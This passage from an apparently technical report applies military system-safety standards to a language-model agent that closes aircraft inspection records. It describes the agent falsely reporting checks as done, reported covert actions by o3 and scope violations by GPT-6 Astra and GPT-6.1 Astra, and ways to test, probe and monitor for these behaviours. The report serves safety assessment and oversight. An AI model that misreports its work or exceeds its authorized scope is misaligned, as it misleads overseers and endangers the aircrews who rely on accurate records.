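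At index 1, however, the manager can't choose to complete every task, because a code analysis of the weights isn't available at any price. The manager can only ask for acceptance of a High risk. Suppose one operator spends $400,000 on all the other tasks and on a thorough propensity evaluation, and another spends nothing. Both record High because both have incomplete tasks. An official who sees only the ratings can't tell the two apart, and the second operator has no reason to start testing. If 30 programs bring in agents at index 1, all 30 will ask officials to accept the risk from the same missing task, and the officials may soon sign routinely.

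This becomes a waiver in practice if the official who accepts the risk never asks what the program did in place of the missing analysis. Formally it isn't one, because the program has followed the standard and the official has accepted a stated risk.

The problem is mostly at the top of the scale. At index 2, the design analysis is only partly possible, so an honest program would record a Serious risk. At index 3, the program needs requirements analysis, architecture analysis and testing, all of which it can complete for a language model. The program can therefore complete the required tasks in the advice configuration, but not in the current arrangement. In effect, the rule gives operators a reason to take authority away from the agent, which Nagy and Sivapragasam also recommend. Doing so works well for inspection records, where people can decide from the signatures, but helps much less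 when the agent is useful only because it acts faster than a person can.

For those uses, a program could seek approval for a substitute. Appendix B advises that a tailored matrix should meet or exceed the standard's tasks, and under the joint guide the acquirer checks that tailored tasks meet the standard's intent. A propensity evaluation would not meet these criteria as a general replacement for code analysis, because a reviewer reading code can find a fault that no test has triggered. Reading a model's weights does not reveal such faults, so an official could reasonably require a propensity evaluation for the model and keep code analysis for the surrounding software. Until someone approves that substitution, the rating should stay at High, with an attached list of what the program completed and what it could not.

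### Proposed substitutes

Devoid and Middendorf argue in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems* that components built with machine learning need a specialized safety process. The 2018 joint guide doesn't provide one, and none of its requirements-phase tasks deals with training data or learned behavior. Other groups have proposed parts of such a process.

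The Army's aviation safety office approached the problem through materiel release, the procedure by which the Army certifies that equipment is safe for soldiers who use it as intended. Mutuel, who presented the work in a 2024 webinar, considered the current safety requirements probably not adapted to AI. The presentation marks seven safety concerns over the life of a trained model:

1. Defining safety data and identifying the hazards in it.
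2. Setting training requirements that cover safety.
3. Limiting how far developers may prune the model.
4. Keeping training and testing independent.
5. Making validation comprehensive.
6. Implementing the operational domain.
7. Feeding experience from the field back into risk management.

Two of these directly concern tendencies. Pruning removes parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller or faster, and the pruned model may behave differently from the one testers examined. Feedback from the field could reveal how often an agent misbehaves in real work, if someone notices the misbehavior. The list doesn't include a propensity evaluation. Mutuel describes system-theoretic analysis, such as STPA, as "an avenue but not a complete solution".

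The Navy-funded work by Nagy and Sivapragasam focuses on data. They would have engineers check, for each interface, whether corrupted input could produce variations that the model should have been trained on, and whether enough realistic examples exist. They also ask whether the training data came from live events or simulations, and whether an independent party will review it. For the inspection agent, these questions could expose a weakness with blurred photographs or uploads that stop halfway. They would do little to identify an agent that reads the record correctly, notices the gap and closes the record anyway.

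Civil aviation has similar priorities. SAE International (2025) described a draft standard that sets requirements for performance, data quality and the development process. The draft treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or not. Delseny and colleagues, whose working group included engineers from Airbus, Thales and Renault, limited their study to supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. They left out reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. If rewards for convincing reports taught the agent to overstate its work, a process built on that study would not cover the stage of training that caused the problem.

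Three other kinds of evidence come closer to the tendency itself:

| Evidence | What engineers examine | What it would show about false closures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data lineage | Where the data came from, who changed it and what the training rewarded | A possible cause, but not whether the agent has the tendency | The developer's records |
| Propensity evaluation | What the agent does in ordinary jobs with planted gaps | How often it closes the record anyway in those situations, but not why | Permission to run the agent |
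| Audit of model internals | The numbers the model computes as it works | Whether information about the gap was present in the model when it closed the record | The weights, or an auditor who has them |

Lineage is most useful for the later stages of training. Nobody can read all the text a language model learned from, but the examples and scoring rules used to train it as an agent may be few enough to review. If the scorers saw only the model's final report and not its work, that is a reason to test whether the model falsely reports completing tasks, though not proof that it does.

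An audit of a model's internals can help separate causes that look identical from outside. Engineers can run the agent on several thousand records, half of them with a missing check, and train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the halves apart using only the model's internal values. They then apply the probe to new records that the agent closed falsely. If it detects the gap in most of them, the information was present in the model, and clearer photographs won't solve the problem. If it doesn't, the agent may have misread the records. However, a probe may respond to something that merely accompanies gaps, such as shorter uploads, and information can be present in a model without affecting what it does.

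The propensity evaluation should carry the most weight of the three because it is the only one that measures the behavior. It is still limited by sample size and by the chance that the agent recognizes a test. The other two help engineers decide which situations to test and what to fix afterwards.

A program also needs a way to combine such evidence. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose claims-based assurance for the Department of Defense, with the aim of fielding AI quickly without overlooking critical risks. In this approach, a program makes claims about the system and supports each one with evidence. The operator might claim that the agent falsely closes fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the records that have a gap, including at the end of a shift. That claim could prompt a reviewer to ask which tests covered the end of a shift, whereas a box marked "code analysis incomplete" doesn't. Programs can do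 this without a new standard, because the joint guide already lists a safety case, a structured argument of the same kind, among the documents a customer can request.

### The 62 gaps and revision F

The joint working group on MIL-STD-882E could write tasks like these into the standard. Its technical members began looking for gaps in the text on 31 May 2023, and Hales reports that they expected to sort and rank their findings within two or three months. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega reported 62 gaps, each with an outline of a proposed correction. The voting members met six times between August and October that year to discuss the gaps and their priorities.

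DeLuca and Vega give the number of gaps but don't list them, so it is unclear from their briefing how many concern software or AI. There are indirect signs that some do. The authorities behind the joint software guide take part in the working group as specialists. Mutuel lists AI and machine learning, along with civilian harm, as subjects for revision F. *System Safety Engineering*, an undated web page from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), calls it "imperative" to develop the discipline further because of autonomous systems, AI features and the growing complexity of software.

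Even if the Defense Standardization Council approves a revision, the first one may not include AI tasks. The Air Force would prepare revision F in increments and then decide what goes into a revision G. A safety supplement that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued on 1 May still refers to revision E for high risks. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) found that current rules often lack even the terms needed to test and evaluate aircraft with AI.

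A program that signs a contract now will therefore get the 2012 tasks unless it adds its own. For the inspection agent, the operator could specify the planted-gap tests, the number of records, the conditions those records must include and the result that would return the agent to an advisory role. If the operator leaves these out, the supplier can meet every term of the contract without testing what the agent does when a check is missing.

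## Reducing, accepting and re-assessing the risk

In the illustrative figures for the inspection agent, the probability of a crash over the fleet's life is 0.002 if the engineers ignore the surges. That is Occasional, so the code is 1C and the risk is High. The operator can reduce the risk, ask an official to accept it, or do some of both. Any reduction or acceptance holds only until the model, its tools or its work changes.

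### The order of precedence

The Department of Defense ranks five kinds of measures from most to least effective. A program works down the list as far as cost, schedule and performance require. For fuel that drips into a hot engine bay, they could look like this:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material: route the fuel line outside the bay.
2. Alter the design so that the mishap is less severe or less likely: fit a better seal.
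3. Add an engineered feature or device: install a valve that shuts off the fuel when pressure drops.
4. Add a warning device: install a vapor alarm.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment: tell mechanics to inspect the seal every week.

For Catastrophic and Critical mishaps, programs should avoid using the fifth kind as the only measure.

The drafters didn't say where measures for a language model belong. These placements seem the most defensible:

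| Measure | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's authority | 1 or 2 | The agent can't take the action, whatever its tendency |
| Retrain the model | 2 | The weights are part of the software's design, but the tendency may remain |
| Block bad outputs with a filter or an independent check | 3 | The feature interrupts the sequence that leads to the mishap |
| Alert the operators | 4 | A person has to notice and act |
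| Write system prompts and usage rules | 5 | The model or the user has to comply |

Removing an agent's authority ranks first in the standard's order of precedence only if the hazard depends entirely on that authority. An agent that works on a copy of the maintenance database can't delete the original, so that hazard is eliminated. The hazard in the inspection log has other causes, such as a mechanic's false signature. Taking away the agent's permission to close records removes only one cause, so it counts as a design alteration.

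Retraining is harder to place. It doesn't belong in fifth place just because "training" is listed there, since that word means instructing people. New weights are a new design, which supports second place, design alteration. But the order assumes that a higher-ranked measure works better, and retraining may reduce a tendency only in situations that resemble the training. OpenAI's training of o3 sharply reduced covert actions in Apollo Research's tests but didn't end them. Anyone who followed the order literally could retrain the model, call the design alteration feasible and never install the signature program, even though the signature program might catch far more false closures. The Department also requires an estimate of how much each option would reduce the risk, and the operator should choose by that estimate rather than by rank.

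An output filter checks a model's output and can block it. The signature program similarly refuses a closure when a required signature is missing. Both belong in third place if they stop the closure themselves, but they are warning devices if they only flag it for review.

Because false closures are rare, most alerts will be false alarms. At the ordinary rate of 1 in 10,000, the agent makes about 10 false closures a year. If a monitor flags all 10 and also 1 percent of the correct closures, the release staff will receive about 1,010 alerts a year, of which 10 are real. After a few months of finding nothing wrong, they may stop checking.

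A system prompt is text that the operator puts in front of every task, such as "never close a record with a missing check". Fifth place is the safer choice for it, although an engineer could argue that it is a design alteration because it is part of the software and changes what the machine does. A prompt works only if the model complies each time, just as a written procedure works only if a mechanic follows it. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks in simulation after testers had clarified its instructions. An operator whose only protection against a crash is a prompt and a usage policy is doing what the Department advises against.

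### Retraining and level F

The Department of Defense doesn't accept doctrine, training, warnings or protective equipment as grounds for level F. These measures change only how people respond to the hazard and leave the hazard itself in place, as when a mechanic is trained and wears gloves but still works next to leaking fuel.

This rule doesn't mention retraining a model, and a design change can reach level F. But level F means "incapable of occurrence", and retraining can't make a false closure impossible without making the agent useless. The agent's job requires it to mark checks as done and close records, and a false closure is the same action as a correct one, with only the record being different. Retraining can make the agent more selective about when it takes that action.

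Retraining has a better chance with an ability the job doesn't require, such as writing code to break into servers. Even then, the program would have to show that the ability is absent, not just that the model didn't display it in tests. A mathematical proof about the weights could in principle show this. For false closures, the proof would need a formal definition of adequate evidence covering every photograph and note a mechanic might upload, and nobody has one.

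Retraining can therefore lower the probability level but not eliminate the hazard. If the other illustrative values stay the same, a program that relied on retraining alone would need about 1.2 million clean runs on records with a missing check even to call a crash Improbable (Level E) over the fleet's life.

### Verifying a claimed reduction

The optional Task 401 adds detail to the standard's requirement to check every measure. The contractor considers induced or simulated failures and has to run tests when analysis or inspection isn't enough to show whether a measure is adequate. Where tests aren't feasible, the contractor recommends other methods, such as engineering analysis, mockups or simulation.

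For the inspection agent, a record with a planted gap is equivalent to an induced failure. Engineers can easily confirm that a measure is in place in the signature program by inspecting the installed code. For a retrained model, they have to confirm that the version in service is the one that passed the tests.

To move from 1C to 1D over the fleet's life, the operator has to bring the probability of a crash below 0.001, half its present value. The amount of evidence depends heavily on the measure:

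- **Retraining.** The new model must close fewer than 1 in 400 of the records that have a gap, compared with 1 in 200 now. At 95 percent confidence, this takes about 1,200 clean runs on such records. The earlier figure of 60,000 runs was for ordinary records, of which only 2 percent have a gap.
- **The signature program.** It must catch more than half of the agent's false closures. Five planted false closures, all caught, would support that claim, because a program that caught only half would pass with a probability of 3 percent.

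Five trials are too few to rely on, but the comparison shows why an independent barrier is easier to verify than a rare behavior. The trials also need to be varied. For example, if a mechanic signs for a check he skipped, the signature program allows the closure, and an inspector who trusts the signature may also miss the defect. The test set should include such cases about as often as they occur in the workshop.

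Surges raise the probability of a crash to about 0.05, which is 1B, so the operator needs a larger reduction, of more than fiftyfold, to reach 1D. To achieve this, the signature program could miss no more than about 1 false closure in 52. Showing that the program meets this limit would take about 155 planted cases under surge conditions without a miss.

Some rules limit the credit for human checks regardless of test results. Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test center, puts the rate of human error in safety-critical work at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 in its local supplement, *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026). A program there that uses human action as a major mitigation can't rate the mishap's probability below level C, so adding a clerk could not bring the example to 1D. The limit is crude, since a crash also requires a defect that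 matters, but it keeps a program from lowering a rating just by requiring another signature.

The tests should also look for new hazards. Under Task 303 (test and evaluation participation), the contractor analyzes results for these as well as for the effectiveness of existing measures. For example, a retrained agent might make no false closures but send mechanics 50 queries a shift, until the mechanics start confirming checks without looking. A tester who counted only false closures would record the retraining as a success.

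### Who accepts the risk

Whatever risk remains needs a signature before anyone is exposed to it. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the engineering instruction, assigns the decision by risk level:

| Risk level | Who accepts it | User representative |
|---|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, who heads acquisition for a military department or agency, or the defense acquisition executive | Must formally concur first |
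| Serious | An official at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs | Must formally concur first |
| Medium or Low | The program manager | Takes part, but formal concurrence isn't required |

Lowering the inspection agent's risk from 1C to 1D therefore moves the decision to accept it from the top acquisition official to someone one level down. This gives a program a reason to choose an exposure that lowers the rating. If it rates a crash over one aircraft's life instead of the fleet's, the risk drops to Serious without any new safeguard.

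The 2012 text of the standard refers to a different instruction, 5000.02. A transition table in the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020) shows that the Department has since moved its engineering rules out of that instruction. The instruction still includes a more general requirement that the program manager consult the user representative on which safety risks the program must eliminate or mitigate and which it can accept.

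Instruction 5000.02 changed again on 8 April 2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists this as Change 2, and AFACPO's *New DoWI 5000.02 incorporated into Modernization Process Model v26.04.17* (2026), a notice on an Air Force acquisition site, confirms the date. Neither source describes the change. The log shows no update to 5000.88 since November 2020, so the assignments in the table very probably still apply, but a program should check the new text of 5000.02 before citing it.

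Two other reforms have made the titles less certain. A memo described in GovWin's *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes* directs the Department to turn its program executive offices into organizations under portfolio acquisition executives, who will presumably now accept Serious risks. The standard also defines the user representative for fielding through JCIDS, a requirements process that the Department replaced on 15 January 2026. Until the definition is updated, a program should record by name who fills each role.

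The user representative for the inspection agent should come from the command that flies the aircraft, at a level equal to that of the accepting official. Although the maintenance office uses the software, it is the aircrews who would die in a crash. For a test, the standard explicitly assigns the role to the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed.

The user representative's concurrence is necessary but not sufficient for accepting the risk. A 2012 briefing in the archive of NDIA, a defense industry association, describes it as a recommendation, after which the official can still refuse the risk. According to Air Force slides from NDIA (2015), a system with a High risk should not be used unless the acquisition executive and the user representative agree to accept that risk.

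### Signing for an unknown probability

The matrix has no "unknown" option. An official who accepts a risk signs for a code such as 1C, and the code looks the same whether it is based on 100,000 observed closures or on judgment in a meeting. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex forbids its staff to exclude a hazard just because they can't quantify it, and requires them to make conservative assumptions and explain them.

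The operator can apply that principle by using the highest level that the evidence doesn't rule out. Without any tests of the model, the engineers have to assume that it closes every record with a gap. With the other illustrative values unchanged and no surges, this gives an expected 0.4 crashes over the fleet's life, or 1A. After 300 clean runs on records with gaps, they can rule out rates above 1 percent, which lowers the expected number to 0.004, or 1C. About 1,200 clean runs lower it to 1D. Both 1A and 1C are High, so the same official decides in either case despite the hundredfold difference in expected crashes. A different official decides at 1D.

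Under this method, the program can improve the rating by testing more, whereas a best guess gives it no reason to. The method can still rate a good model too harshly, because 300 clean runs may come from an agent that never errs. The official should also see the exposure, the model version, the test conditions, the number of runs and the assumptions behind the other links, because the code omits them. The same page should include the default rating for incomplete software tasks.

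An official who finds this insufficient evidence can accept a smaller risk, such as only the event risk of a three-month trial in which the agent works alongside the clerks and its closures don't count. The trial exposes aircrews to almost no extra risk and produces evidence for the larger decision. Another safeguard is to give the acceptance an expiry date. At Arnold, approval of a hazard analysis lapses after one year if the risk is High, two years if Serious and three if Medium or Low. Even one year may be too long for a model that its developer replaces every few months.

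### When the supplier changes the model

Suppose the operator's supplier updates the hosted model overnight. In the morning, the agent has the same name, screen, instructions and permissions, and neither the drawings nor the operator's code has changed, but the agent now accepts incomplete lists more often.

Under the standard, this is still a software change, which the program office has to track like any other. It must also have procedures that make its risk staff aware of such changes. Task 304, if the contract includes it, has the contractor repeat the safety process for several kinds of documents and events. The weak point is that a document usually has to exist before anyone reviews it:

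| Event | What should trigger a new assessment | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier announces a new version | Task 304 review of a change notice | The contract may not treat the announcement as a change notice |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | The duty to track software changes | Nobody knows that there is anything to review |
| Supervisors start asking the agent whether repairs can wait | The duty to track changes in users and missions | No technical change appears in any record |
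| A clerk finds a false closure | Task 304 review of a software deficiency report | Staff may correct the record and report nothing |
| An aircraft crashes | Task 304 mishap analysis, and support for the investigation | The agent's part may not be visible in the wreckage |
| Another operator has an accident with the same model | Task 304 review of mishaps in similar systems | The other operator may not publish it |

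The contract can close the first gap by defining every new model version, prompt, tool or sampling setting as a change notice. To detect silent updates, the operator has to watch the agent's behavior. It could run the agent every night on 50 records with planted gaps and suspend it after three or more false closures. At the present false-closure rate of 1 in 200, this would cause a false alarm about once in 500 nights. If an update raised the rate to 1 in 10, the test would have an 89 percent chance of catching it on the first night.

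The illustrative update made the agent close half of all records with gaps, which produced 19 false closures in a week. The nightly test would almost certainly have caught it after one day, with about three false closures. A smaller change, from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100, would probably go unnoticed for weeks. The operator should also replace the test records regularly, because testing the same 50 records shows little about how the agent behaves in other situations, and the supplier might end up training on them.

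Once an operator knows that the risk of a system already in use has risen, Department policy, as described in the NDIA slides, is to obtain acceptance of the new risk immediately or stop using the system. Stopping is easier for an inspection agent than for an aircraft, provided that the operator still employs enough clerks to close 274 records a day. An operator that has dismissed them will feel strong pressure to get the new risk accepted instead. Keeping the previous version available is cheaper than keeping the clerks, but it only works if the supplier agrees.

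It is less clear whether every update needs a new signature. The Department of Defense requires one when a program finds a new hazard or a known risk turns out to be higher. The 2012 briefing from NDIA is stricter, with each acceptance valid only for a given configuration and operating conditions, and Arnold requires re-acceptance after any modification. Under the strict reading, an acquisition executive would receive 12 requests a year from every such program with monthly updates, and would probably stop reading them.

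A better arrangement is for the official to accept a set of limits along with the first version. That acceptance would also cover a later version if it passes the agreed tests with results at least as good. Otherwise, the later version would go back to the official. The program would have to document the limits as part of the accepted configuration. A new version could still pass every test and have a tendency that nobody has thought to test for.

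### A proposed incident reporting program

Most of the gaps in the table are gaps in information, and a proposal in Congress could fill some of them. In May 2026, a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a central program for reporting, tracking, analyzing and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Department, as part of the draft defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 (H.R. 8800). *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the proposal and notes that no federal program monitors such incidents comprehensively.

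The draft's definition of an incident includes cases in which an AI system causes unintended harm or foreseeably could, operates outside approved guardrails, or materially degrades performance. A vulnerability can be a systemic issue that could lead to unauthorized behavior. Under these definitions, the operator could report an agent that moved a due date even if a clerk caught the change within the hour. The program would therefore collect evidence about tendencies before anyone was hurt.

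That would help most with tendencies that recur across programs, as in the earlier example of 40 programs that use the same model. A central office could see that their separate reports concerned one model. To turn the count into a rate, it would also need to know how many tasks the programs ran, so reports should include that number and the model version.

The draft would protect service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors who report in good faith. The protection for contractors is limited, because it only rules out adverse contract action based on a report "alone". It does not settle what happens if the Department finds other grounds while following up the report. Wiley also considers it unclear who would have to report, and expects that contractors might hesitate to share unfinished models with the government. If reporting is voluntary, a low number of reports could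 mean that a model behaves well or that its supplier reports little.

When Wiley published its alert on 2 June 2026, the proposal was still a subcommittee text, and the full committee was due to consider it two days later. A program should therefore write its own reporting duties into the contract rather than assume the proposal has become law.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also refuse a behavioral risk before any customer has to assess it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved the release in September, after internal tests of deception and scope. The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

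In the standard's terms, this resembles an official declining to accept a risk, which keeps the system from being fielded. It also shows that a tendency can decide whether a system is fielded even if no component has failed and no mishap has followed. But OpenAI had to make a different judgment from a military program's. The inspection operator can rate the severity of a false closure because it knows what its aircraft do. A developer that releases a model to the public doesn't know whether customers will connect it to a canteen's stock list or a hospital's drug pumps. Because the developer has so little control over severity, it makes sense to judge the tendency itself and refuse to accept it if it is too strong.

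The decision also lacked the separation of roles that the Department requires. OpenAI built the model, ran the tests and decided on the release. In a military program, an official above the program must accept a High risk, and a representative of the users must concur. A company can reverse its own decision without asking anyone who would bear the risk. Refusing to release one version also doesn't settle whether the risk from related models is acceptable. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which had also exceeded its scope in government tests.

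The inspection operator can use a developer's refusal to rule out a model, but an approval is much less useful because it doesn't show how often the agent will close a record with a check missing. The operator's own officials still have to accept that risk.
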